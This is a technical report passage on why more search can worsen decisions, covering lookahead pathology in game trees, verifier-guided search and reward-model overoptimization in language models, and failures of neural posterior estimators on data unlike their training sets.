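The optimizer's curse arises when a program scores complete candidates and keeps the best. Many searches also pass scores up a tree, from later stages to earlier ones. Game programs traditionally do this by minimaxing. The program looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions there with an evaluation function, and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move with the best score for that player. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimaxing in 1980 and found to his surprise that the values passed up the tree were somewhat less trustworthy than the evaluations they came from. It had long been assumed that looking further ahead improves play.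 Dana Nau, a computer scientist, independently found the same effect, now called lookahead pathology, in a large class of games.

A game tree with two moves in every position is enough to show how more search enlarges errors. A position is won if the player to move can force a win, which requires at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent. Each position at the bottom of the tree is lost with probability 0.382, independently of the others. A position higher up is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. This happens with probability 0.618² = 0.382, so the share of lost positions is the same at every level. The evaluation function misjudges each bottom position with probability 0.1.

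A lost position one level up has two moves, both to positions that are won for the opponent. The program classifies it as lost only if it evaluates both correctly, which has probability 0.81, so the error rate for lost positions rises to 19%. For won positions it falls to 7.1%, because a mistake about one move often doesn't change the result. The average over all positions is 11.7%, worse than the evaluation function's 10%. Repeating the calculation gives the middle column below.

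| Levels searched | Error rate, sibling values independent | Error rate, sibling values equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 0.3% |

The last column changes only the assumption about positions that follow from the same position (siblings), which now always have the same true value. Half of all positions are lost, and the evaluation errors remain independent. A won position then has two winning moves, and the program overlooks the win only if it misjudges both, which happens with probability 0.01. Evaluating similar siblings amounts to measuring the same value repeatedly, so deeper search averages out the noise. If siblings were equal throughout a game, the player's choice of move would never matter, so real games fall between this assumption and the earlier one.

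Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, used simulations to test the role of sibling values. In P-games, a computer fills a board with wins and losses at random. One player cuts the board into vertical sections and keeps one, the other cuts that section horizontally and keeps one piece, and they alternate until one square is left, which decides the game. N-games have the same rules, but the value of a square depends on the sum of random numbers assigned to the moves that lead to it, so squares reached through many of the same moves tend to have the same value. The evaluation function was the share of favourable squares left on the board.

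Each test was a choice between a winning and a losing move, with 3,200 games per setting. With five options per move and seven moves left, the share of correct choices in P-games fell from 59.4% at a search depth of one to 53.8% at a depth of five, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In N-games it rose from 96.9% to 99.8%. At a depth of six, the search was close enough to the end of the game to be exact, and both figures were 100%. With only two options per move, accuracy in P-games instead rose from 76.2% to 81.1% over the same depths.

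Nau (1980) had already proved, in *Pathology on Game Trees*, that deeper search can bring a program's choice of move closer to random in certain regular trees. In these trees, every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones. For almost every evaluation function, and all but finitely many values of m and n, the probability of a correct choice approaches m/(m + n), the probability under random choice, as the search gets deeper. This happens because all the moves increasingly receive the same score, and the program breaks the tie at random.

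Chess programs had meanwhile been getting stronger with depth for years, so something in real games must prevent the pathology. One explanation is that sibling positions are similar, since a single move rarely changes everything on the board. Judea Pearl proposed another, which Nau's 1983 article summarizes. Pearl showed that, for one class of games, avoiding the pathology requires the evaluation error to shrink by more than half with each further level. The pathology disappears if some branches end early at random, because the program knows the value of a finished game exactly. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* describes a threshold for each position's probability of ending the game, above which the tree avoids the pathology.

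*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) assigns positions real-number values and reports that modelling the evaluation error appropriately is enough to eliminate the pathology. In a 2010 synthesis, Nau and colleagues found the pathology strongest with many moves per position, dissimilar sibling positions and an evaluation function that takes few distinct values. They also found it in some chess sub-games and variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

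A program can also change the rule it uses to pass scores upward. Minimaxing treats noisy scores as exact. Pearl suggested treating them as probabilities of winning and multiplying them, because the player who has just moved wins only if every reply by the opponent fails. In Nau's P-games with two options per move and ten moves left, increasing the search depth from one to eight lowered the accuracy of minimaxing from 67.5% to 58.1% and raised that of the product rule from 67.0% to 74.7%. But in direct play at a depth of six, the product rule won only 54% of the games. In N-games, where the assumption of independent probabilities is false, the two rules did about equally well.

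### Monte Carlo tree search

Modern programs such as AlphaGo replaced plain minimaxing with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one position at a time and scores each move by the average of the evaluations below it. The usual version, UCT, chooses where to look next by adding to this average a bonus for rarely visited moves. With unlimited search, UCT finds the best move. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether more search could make its choices worse before it converges on that move.

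One study ran UCT, a tree search algorithm, on artificial games in which every position is won or lost and a parameter, the critical rate, sets how unforgiving the game is. At a rate of 1, every position where the player can still win has exactly one move that keeps the win. The study used 500 games per setting and search budgets from 10 to 100,000 steps, and took the evaluations from distributions measured with the chess engine Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions for every number of moves per position, exploration bonus and evaluation function tested. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large exploration bonus, and at 0.5 the effect almost disappeared.

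Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that a search that explores too evenly can fail in this way even with perfect evaluations. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, all positions below the correct move are wins for the player two moves into the game, as are half of those below the wrong move. After two more moves the shares are 75% and 62.5%, after another two they are 69% and 66%, and both approach two thirds. A program that averages evenly over deep positions can therefore barely distinguish the moves. It fails because it uses an average instead of the best reply, not because search enlarges errors in the evaluations.

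How often this affects real games is an open question, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave tests in real domains to later work. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a measured critical rate above 0.9, but the rate varies during a chess game, while their model holds it constant. On the classical P-games, UCT showed few signs of pathology.

### Search without an opponent

The error rates in the table above don't transfer to a system that searches for explanations, because its tree of partial hypotheses has no levels where an adversary picks the worst continuation. But deeper lookahead can lead to worse actions even without an adversary. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko et al., 2003) showed this pathology when a single agent plans a path, for instance a unit in a strategy game that must move before it has finished searching. It can happen even if the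 estimate of the remaining distance is admissible (never too high) and consistent (never falling by more than the length of the step just taken). *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) found that both properties affect the pathology, consistency more than admissibility.

The optimizer's curse alone can produce something similar. Suppose everything in branch A is worth 1, everything in branch B is worth 0, and each evaluation has a standard normal error. With one evaluation per branch, A gets the higher score 76% of the time. If a deeper search finds ten endpoints in B but still only one in A, and scores each branch by its highest-scoring endpoint, A wins 32% of the time. With 100 endpoints in B, A wins 8% of the time. The evaluation function is as accurate as before, but the worse branch has more chances of a lucky error. Averaging each branch's endpoints instead would raise A's share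 to 83% with ten endpoints in B and 84% with 100.

This example applies to hypotheses with little change. Some kinds of theory have many variants because they have more details to adjust. A search that ranks each kind of theory by its best-scoring variant will favour those kinds more as it searches further. Bayes' rule counters this by spreading the prior over the variants and adding up their posterior weights. A search through partial theories should likewise add up the weights of their completions. Taking only the largest weight at best approximates that sum, and is acceptable when one completion outweighs all the rest.

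Summing over completions helps with small errors in the score, which partly cancel. It helps less with large errors, because the score estimates the logarithm of a completion's weight and the sum adds the weights themselves. A score 10 nats too high multiplies a completion's weight by about 22,000, so that completion may outweigh thousands of correctly scored ones. The conclusion about rare large errors therefore holds for summing as well as for picking the best completion. Nguyen and Ramanujan's result about averages mostly does not apply here. Averaging misleads UCT because a game's value depends on best play, but a hypothesis search needs the total weight, which is exactly the average over completions multiplied by their number. In practice, though, a sample may miss the few completions that make up most of the total.

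The findings about siblings suggest that more search is likely to enlarge errors when similar hypotheses can differ greatly in value. Two proof sketches that differ in one step, for example, may be a valid proof and a worthless one. Two causal theories that differ in one minor link will often explain the data about equally well, so evaluating both gives the search two estimates of nearly the same quantity. Early endings also have a counterpart in hypothesis search. If a partial theory already rules out the observed data, its weight is zero however the search completes it, and a score that assigns that zero gives the search some exact values. Noisy measurements, though, seldom rule out a theory completely.

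None of these results comes from search inside a network trained for inference. The formulas for the curse hold for any process that selects on a noisy score, so they would apply to an internal search to the extent that its errors resemble those assumed. The game results depend on particular trees and rules for combining scores, and a trained network might use neither. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that users of tree search plot decision quality against the search budget before they deploy it. A network that searches within a single pass has no budget to vary, but researchers can make this plot for recurrent networks, such as those trained on Sokoban, by letting them run additional rounds before reading the answer.

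## Experiments in which search exploited a learned evaluator

Researchers can easily use language models to measure how the quality of a search's decisions changes with its budget. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a second network (the verifier) scores them, and the researcher checks how often the top-scoring solution is correct as the number of candidates grows. The verifier's score stands in for an internal score, and correctness for the true value of a hypothesis. The search runs outside the networks.

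### How noise misleads a guided search

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyze searches that rely on a process reward model, a verifier that scores a partial solution after every step. The search extends the partial solutions with high scores and drops the rest. In their error model, a partial solution τ at step t gets the score

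V̂(τ) = V(τ) + β(τ) + ε,

where V is its true value, β is a fixed bias of limited size, and ε is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The limit on the bias and the size of the noise may shrink as the solution gets longer but never grow, because early steps reveal little about the final answer.

A partial solution is viable if it can still lead to the right answer. Suppose a search has N* viable and N⁻ non-viable candidates and keeps only the one with the highest score. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for any number λ,

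P(the search keeps a non-viable candidate) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^N* × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^N⁻].

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, and Γ is the largest advantage in V + β that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one. The proof places a cutoff at a distance λ above the best viable candidate's V + β. The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate has noise above λ, which keeps them all below the cutoff. The second is a lower bound on the probability that at least one non-viable candidate exceeds the cutoff. When both happen, the search chooses a non-viable candidate.

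Suppose σ = 1, there is no bias, and every viable candidate is worth 2 units more than every non-viable one, so Γ = 2. With one viable candidate among 16, the bound is highest near λ = −0.5, where it equals 0.309 × 0.646 = 0.20. The bound is fairly loose, since numerical integration gives an exact probability of a wrong choice of 41% in this case.

| Viable candidates | Non-viable candidates | Lower bound from the theorem | Exact probability of a wrong choice |
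|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20% | 41% |
| 1 | 63 | 39% | 62% |
| 4 | 60 | 7% | 20% |

In this model, generating four times as many candidates makes the choice worse if all the new ones are non-viable, and better if the viable ones multiply too. Joo and Klabjan conclude that a wider search helps only if the extra viable candidates outweigh the extra chances for a non-viable one to score well by luck, which makes noise most dangerous when the language model rarely produces a viable step. Changing only the noise, to σ = 2, raises the 41% in the first row to 74%.

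A search that keeps one candidate per step can't recover from a wrong choice, so it has to choose correctly every time. With a 5% chance of error at each step, it would fail on 40% of ten-step solutions and 79% of thirty-step solutions. According to the abstract, non-viable partial solutions become more likely to get spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper, but the theorems don't show this. In the model, the chance of having made at least one mistake grows with depth, but the noise does not.

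Beam search keeps the w highest-scoring candidates at each step, and it loses the right answer only when w non-viable candidates outscore every viable one. In the example with 16 candidates, keeping four instead of one lowers this probability from 41% to 11%.

Read literally, the definition of viability covers nearly every partial solution, because a language model can always detect a mistake and start again. The theorem describes real searches only if "viable" means something like "reasonably likely to end well". The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful, since a verifier that overrates one solution will probably overrate a close paraphrase of it.

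### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, is aimed at these shared errors. An error common to all candidates cancels when a search compares them, but an error common to one cluster of similar candidates can fill the whole beam with that cluster. Maximin search keeps the set of m candidates with the highest value of

Σ sᵢ − B √(Σ Kᵢⱼ),

where sᵢ is a candidate's score, Kᵢⱼ measures from 0 to 1 how similar the verifier's representations of candidates i and j are, and both sums run over the chosen set. Joo and Klabjan prove that if the verifier's error varies smoothly between similar candidates, and B limits its size in a suitable sense, the subtracted term is the largest total error the set could contain. The method therefore picks the set with the best worst case.

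Suppose the search can keep two candidates. Two nearly identical ones each score 1.0, and a completely different one scores 0.7. The nearly identical pair has a total score of 2 − 2B and a mixed pair has 1.7 − 1.41B, so the search selects the mixed pair once B exceeds about 0.51.

The experiments used two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. The baselines included beam search guided by the reward model's raw scores and best-of-N, which generates N complete solutions and uses the reward model only to choose among them. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

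| Language model and number of candidates | Best-of-N | Guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Across four problem sets, maximin search had the best result in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties. Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17–35% over guided beam search. Averaging the relative gains in their published results gives 28% and 26% for the two models with 16 candidates, but only 3% and 9% with 64. The larger averages depend heavily on the AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each. On AIME 2024 with 16 candidates, Qwen's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a relative gain of 88% that reflects 15 correct answers instead of 8 in 90 attempts.

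Joo and Klabjan also added noise to the scores on a sample of 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered the accuracy of guided beam search by 12.7% in relative terms and that of maximin search by 1.4%. These results fit the theory, but each problem is one percentage point of accuracy, and the paper gives the noise-free accuracy of guided beam search as 76% in one place and 71% in another.

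Guided beam search did worse than best-of-N in nine of the 16 settings and better in five, so using the verifier at every step was often no better than using it once at the end. But increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 64 improved the accuracy of guided beam search in all eight comparisons.

### Guided tree search and best-of-N

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a broader comparison on 23 sets of maths problems. The experiments used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a process reward model of the same size and family.

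| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 solutions, no verifier | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best of 8 solutions | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 options per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 options per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search on cumulative scores | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

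None of the tree searches beat best-of-8 on average, although Monte Carlo tree search generated eleven times as many tokens. The differences between best-of-8 and both beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. One problem set, MMLU-STEM, also lowered Monte Carlo tree search's average, because it scored 31.7% there and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, Monte Carlo tree search would be slightly ahead, at 73.0% to 72.6%. Greedy search was significantly worse than best-of-8, but only by about a point, and using 20 options per step instead of 6 did not help. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, did very badly, partly because it reached a final answer only 53% of the time.

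Selecting solutions with the verifier gained only 1.3 points over majority voting. Perfect selection would have gained 8.4, since at least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time. The correlation between the verifier's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier, which supports the assumption that early scores are noisier. Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions in this experiment, and Cinquin and colleagues suggest that this is why it ranked best among the tree searches.

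The correlation was also higher on the two problem sets used to train the verifier than on the others, until about 30 steps before the end, where it was low for both groups. This resembles the concern about internal scores on off-distribution queries.

Guided search did better in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025). Four tree search methods, each tested on three problem sets, beat best-of-N in 11 of 12 comparisons, but usually used many more tokens. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Monte Carlo tree search got 83.8% right with about 10,700 tokens per problem, while best-of-N got 81.9% with 830. Widening a best-first search from 2 to 10 options per step kept raising accuracy, although the last doubling added only half a point. Search may have done better here because the GSM8K verifier was trained on the same language model's solutions to GSM8K training problems,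 so the search stayed close to the verifier's training data. Neither study tested this explanation.

The scores were still noisy. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten correct solutions per problem, the solutions' scores varied, especially on hard problems. A search that follows such scores keeps switching between paths and leaves many unfinished. Averaging the scores of two verifiers raised the accuracy of a best-first search from 83.6% to 84.8%, and training the verifier on a less noisy target raised it to 84.3%. Doing both raised it to 85.2%, a gain of about 21 of the 1,319 test problems.

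*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives a clearer case of extra search doing harm. Verifier-guided search beat repeated sampling with few samples, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. Generating more candidates for the verifier to choose from did not help, and sometimes lowered accuracy. This happened with both process reward models and value models trained on final outcomes, and it was worse on hard and out-of-distribution problems.

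### Reward models and the rise and fall of true reward

Researchers have run much larger searches with reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how much optimization a reward model can withstand. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then generated n responses to a prompt, chose the one with the highest proxy score, and looked up its gold score.

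As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of search by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of chosen responses and the original distribution, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000.

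The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The fall is gradual as n increases because d grows slowly with n. If the peak were at n = 1,000, then under the formula the gain at n = 60,000 would still be 91% of its maximum, and it would not return to zero until n reached about 50 billion. When the researchers instead trained the language model against the proxy by reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

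Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that the gap depends mainly on the proxy and the amount of optimization.

The optimizer's curse alone does not explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score were a normally distributed gold score plus independent noise, and the noise were either normal or confined to a narrow range, the expected gold score would rise steadily with the proxy score, as in the shrinkage formula. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or other forms of Goodhart's law are involved. The fall would be consistent with rare large errors, or with a proxy that becomes unreliable for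 the unusual responses that heavy selection finds.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true rewards of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and stays within a divergence K of the original can then gain at most

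σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K follows from an inequality that bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest.

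Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root form with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The fit is surprising because the theory assumes that a comparison gives information only about the responses in it, whereas real reward models generalize. The formula describes a limit on improvement rather than a decline, but it suggests how much search is worthwhile. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. For an internal score, the counterpart of those comparisons would be the information from training about the hypotheses relevant to a query, which is much harder to count.

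### When the score is a probability

Verifiers and reward models are not trained to output posterior probabilities. An inference network's score might be closer to one, because its training loss is lowest only when the predicted probability is correct. But search can also exploit small errors in a learned probability, as a translation example with invented numbers illustrates.

A translation model writes one word at a time and is trained on human translations, none of them empty. Suppose it still assigns a probability of 0.1% to stopping before the first word. This error adds only −ln 0.999 ≈ 0.001 nats to its average loss per sentence. Suppose also that a sentence has many good translations, and that the most likely one has 20 words, each with probability 0.7 given the words before it. That translation has probability 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, so the empty output, at 0.001, is more probable than any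 actual translation.

A search that picks the most likely word at each position would never find the empty translation. An exhaustive search for the most probable translation would return it, so a more thorough search gives a worse result. Sampling from the model would produce an empty translation only once in a thousand tries.

The error barely affects the loss because the loss is averaged over translations that people actually write. An exhaustive search picks the highest-scoring output of all possible ones, so an error that is tiny in absolute terms can determine the result. The same could happen with hypotheses. A detailed theory with many variants may have a large total posterior probability even though each variant has only a small one, so a simple theory that is slightly overrated can rank above every variant. Adding up the variants' probabilities would solve this particular problem,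 as it would in translation, where the non-empty outputs together have a probability of 99.9%.

### Learning the search and the score together

In the experiments above, the search ran outside the network, and the verifier stayed fixed during the search and did not learn from the mistakes that the search made with its scores. By contrast, training a network that searches internally would adjust all of its parts together. If the network often picked overrated hypotheses on the training queries, its worse answers would raise the loss, and gradient descent could change the score, the amount of search or the way the network uses the result.

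Joo and Klabjan describe three similar methods for language models, ReST-MCTS*, V-STaR and PRIME, which retrain the language model, the verifier or the reward on the outputs they produce together. This reduces the mismatch between the outputs the verifier was trained on and those it scores during search, but it requires further training and, in some cases, correct answers. The methods show that a score can adapt to the search that uses it. An inference network would get such feedback on its training queries, but deployed queries come without correct answers, so any correction learned in training has to generalize to them.

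Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the resulting models still overoptimize. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with d as the distance from the original model and GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Its error was half that of a quadratic fit. This is only weak evidence about internal search, because the optimization happened during training and the study did not look for search inside the trained models.

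The Sokoban networks come closer, since they learned their search and their scores together from reward alone. Training compensated for the weak scores only about as far as the training boards required, and on much larger boards the networks lost good routes because they underrated them. But the experiments did not test whether a longer internal search would find more routes that the networks overrate.

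## How trained posterior estimators fail away from their training data

The verifiers learned to grade solutions, and the Sokoban networks learned to choose moves. Networks trained to output a posterior, which scientists already use in astrophysics, neuroscience and hydrology, are closer to the inference networks this report discusses. The usual method, neural posterior estimation (NPE), trains a network on simulated pairs of hypothesis and data, as in the example of the 10,000 nights. Each hypothesis is a set of parameter values θ, and for data x the network outputs a distribution q(θ | x). Training minimizes the average of −log q(θ | x). The exact posterior minimizes this average, but the average covers only simulated data.

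### Four sources of error

An NPE network's output can differ from the true posterior because the network cannot represent that distribution, because a single network has to approximate the posterior for every input, because training was too short or used too few simulations, or because the input is unlike the training data.

Cremer and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the first two of these errors. A variational autoencoder is a generative model of data such as images, trained together with an inference network that infers the hidden variables z behind each image x. Let p be the exact posterior over z, q the network's output for x, and q* the best approximation to p for that x within the same output family. Then

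KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)],

where KL(q ‖ p) is the average of ln(q/p) under q. The first term on the right is the approximation gap, the error that remains even if someone fits the output to this one image. The bracket is the amortization gap, the accuracy lost because a single network produces the outputs for all images. Training maximizes a lower bound on log p(x), and *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) gives the same split for the distance between the bound and log p(x).

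Suppose the exact posterior over two hidden variables is normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the network can output only independent normals. Its best approximation has the correct means and variances of 0.36, which leaves an approximation gap of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats. If the network also sets one mean 0.3 too high, it adds an amortization gap of ½ × 0.3²/0.36 = 0.125 nats.

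Cremer and colleagues found that the approximation and amortization gaps were about equal on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The amortization gap was the larger of the two on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, and much larger on the colour photographs of CIFAR. A bigger inference network reduced the total error, mainly by shrinking the amortization gap. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too flexible an inference network generalizes worse, and limits its capacity to prevent overfitting. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends richer output families to reduce the approximation gap, and further optimization for each data point to reduce the amortization gap, for instance starting from the network's output. This further optimization brings back some of the computation per query.

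Too little training also widens the amortization gap, but more simulations can fix this without changing the network. The number required can be very large. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2025) studies a 31-parameter model of three neurons in a crab's nervous system. About 99% of parameter settings drawn from its prior give implausible voltage traces, and an earlier study used 18 million simulations.

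Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, apply the idea to NPE and to a single observation. They reduce the observed data to a few summary statistics s, such as a mean and a variance. Their amortization gap is the network's loss at s minus the lowest loss that its output family allows there, and they divide it into

Δ(s) = Δ_est(s) + Δ_oos(s).

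The estimation error Δ_est depends on how the training data are distributed around s. If most simulations fall far from s, the network uses its capacity to fit those instead. The out-of-support error Δ_oos arises when s lies outside the range of the simulator's outputs, so the network has to extrapolate. More runs of the same simulator can reduce the estimation error but add no training examples outside that range.

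### An observation far outside the training range

A one-dimensional case shows the effect of extrapolation. Let θ have the prior N(0, 1) and let x be θ plus standard normal noise, so that the likelihood is N(θ, 1). The posterior weight is proportional to

exp[−θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/2] = exp[−(θ − x/2)² − x²/4],

so the exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2), with a standard deviation of 0.71. The simulated observations have mean 0 and variance 2. Suppose a network learns the right answer up to x = 3 but then flattens, so that it reports a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1/2 for every larger x.

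| Observation x | Chance that a simulated observation exceeds x | Exact mean | Network's mean | Error in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 59 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 in 430 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1 in 90,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 5 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

At x = 10, the network gives a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.9, but the correct interval is 3.6 to 6.4. The network's interval is no wider than usual, so nothing in the output indicates a problem. The flattening in the network's estimates adds only 0.002 nats to an average loss of 1.07, so training does little to correct it. About 98% of that penalty comes from observations between 3 and 6.

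Whether a network's output flattens depends on its units. Some, such as the hyperbolic tangent, level off for large inputs, while piecewise linear units continue along a straight line, which in this example could happen to be the right one. Training barely tests either behaviour at x = 10.

### Why MCMC does not drift in the same way

MCMC uses the observation x = 10 directly. To compare θ = 5 with θ = 1.5, it computes both posterior weights, whose exponents are −25 and −37.25. The weight at 5 is e^12.25 (about 209,000) times as large, so a chain that starts at 1.5 soon moves towards 5. The rarity of the observation doesn't matter, because the formula is the same for every x.

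*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, draws the same contrast. If an MCMC sampler converges, it returns the posterior of the assumed model by construction, even when that model describes reality badly. A network's output can drift from that posterior and reflect its training distribution and inductive biases instead. The output may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model.

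This protection holds only if the chain converges and the program computes the real likelihood. Some methods train a network to estimate the likelihood and then run MCMC on the estimate. Kelly and colleagues point out that these networks also have to extrapolate when the observation is unlike the training data. Even a chain that converges would then sample from the wrong posterior.

A network that departs from the assumed model's posterior can give a better answer when that model is wrong. Suppose the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. At x = 10, the posterior under the correct model is then N(0.38, 0.96). The flattened network's mean of 1.5 is much closer to the correct posterior mean than the wrong model's exact mean of 5 is. Studies that compare a network with the true parameters therefore measure something different from studies that compare it with the assumed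 model's posterior.

### Tests on misspecified data

Misspecification means that the assumed model could not have produced the observed data. The studies below also use the word when the real data come from a different prior or contain more noise than the model assumes.

*Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) includes a test where the exact posterior is known. The task was to infer the two-dimensional mean of a normal distribution from 100 observations, with a standard normal prior. The researchers trained each network on 49,920 simulated data sets, then tested it on data that departed from the model in one of four ways: a shifted prior, a wider prior, noisier observations, or some outliers.

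Besides standard NPE, they tested two forms of domain adaptation. Both give the network additional unlabelled data from the misspecified source and add a loss penalty that pushes it to summarize real and simulated data in similar ways. One minimizes a statistical distance between the two sets of summaries. The other trains a second network to tell the two sets apart, and trains the first to produce summaries that the second can't distinguish.

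When the prior was wrong, all the networks did poorly compared with the exact posterior, and the adapted ones did worst. The exact posterior stays accurate because, with 100 observations, its mean is 100/101 of the sample mean. If the true mean is 5, the posterior mean is therefore about 4.95, even though the prior is centred on zero. A network whose training means were drawn from that prior would have had almost no such data in its training set.

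When observations were noisier than the model assumed, standard NPE was less sensitive to this error than the exact posterior was. If the noise variance is 20 instead of the assumed 1, the mean of 100 observations has a standard deviation of 0.45, but the exact posterior under the assumed model still has a standard deviation of 0.10. Adversarial adaptation, the form with the second network, failed badly on these noisier observations. The same network performed well on simulated data, so testing it only there would have missed the failure. On data with outliers, both adapted networks came closer to the true parameters than the exact posterior did, because they largely ignored the outliers.

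In the second experiment, networks reconstructed 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits from blurred versions. Standard NPE had a normalized error of about 0.077 on new images of the kind used in training. The table gives the errors under four changes, with the weakest adaptation penalty the researchers tried.

| Method | Digits from another collection | 25% more blur | 10% of pixels set to black or white | Two rows set to black |
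|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard NPE | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| NPE trained with added noise | 0.312 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.202 |
| Adaptation by statistical distance | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.266 | 0.264 |
| Adversarial adaptation | 0.342 | 0.109 | 0.231 | 0.174 |

The error of standard NPE rose to two to four times its normal level. Some of this increase would affect an exact method too, since extra blur and missing pixels remove information. Every remedy made the results worse for the new collection of digits, which amounts to a change of prior. Elsemüller and colleagues had predicted this, because a method that discards surprising features of the data has less evidence to correct a bad prior.

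Vetter and colleagues ran a similar Gaussian test with TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, pretrained on many synthetic ones. It takes the simulations as part of its input, so it needs no further training for a new problem. With only 100 simulations, both TabPFN and standard NPE got worse as the misspecification increased, and a wrong prior hurt them more than a wrong likelihood. TabPFN held up over a wider range of misspecification. The test measured how well a classifier could tell the network's samples from samples of the posterior for well-specified data. The score therefore mixes departures from the assumed model's posterior with errors in the model itself, and with so few simulations, lack of training probably contributes to it too.

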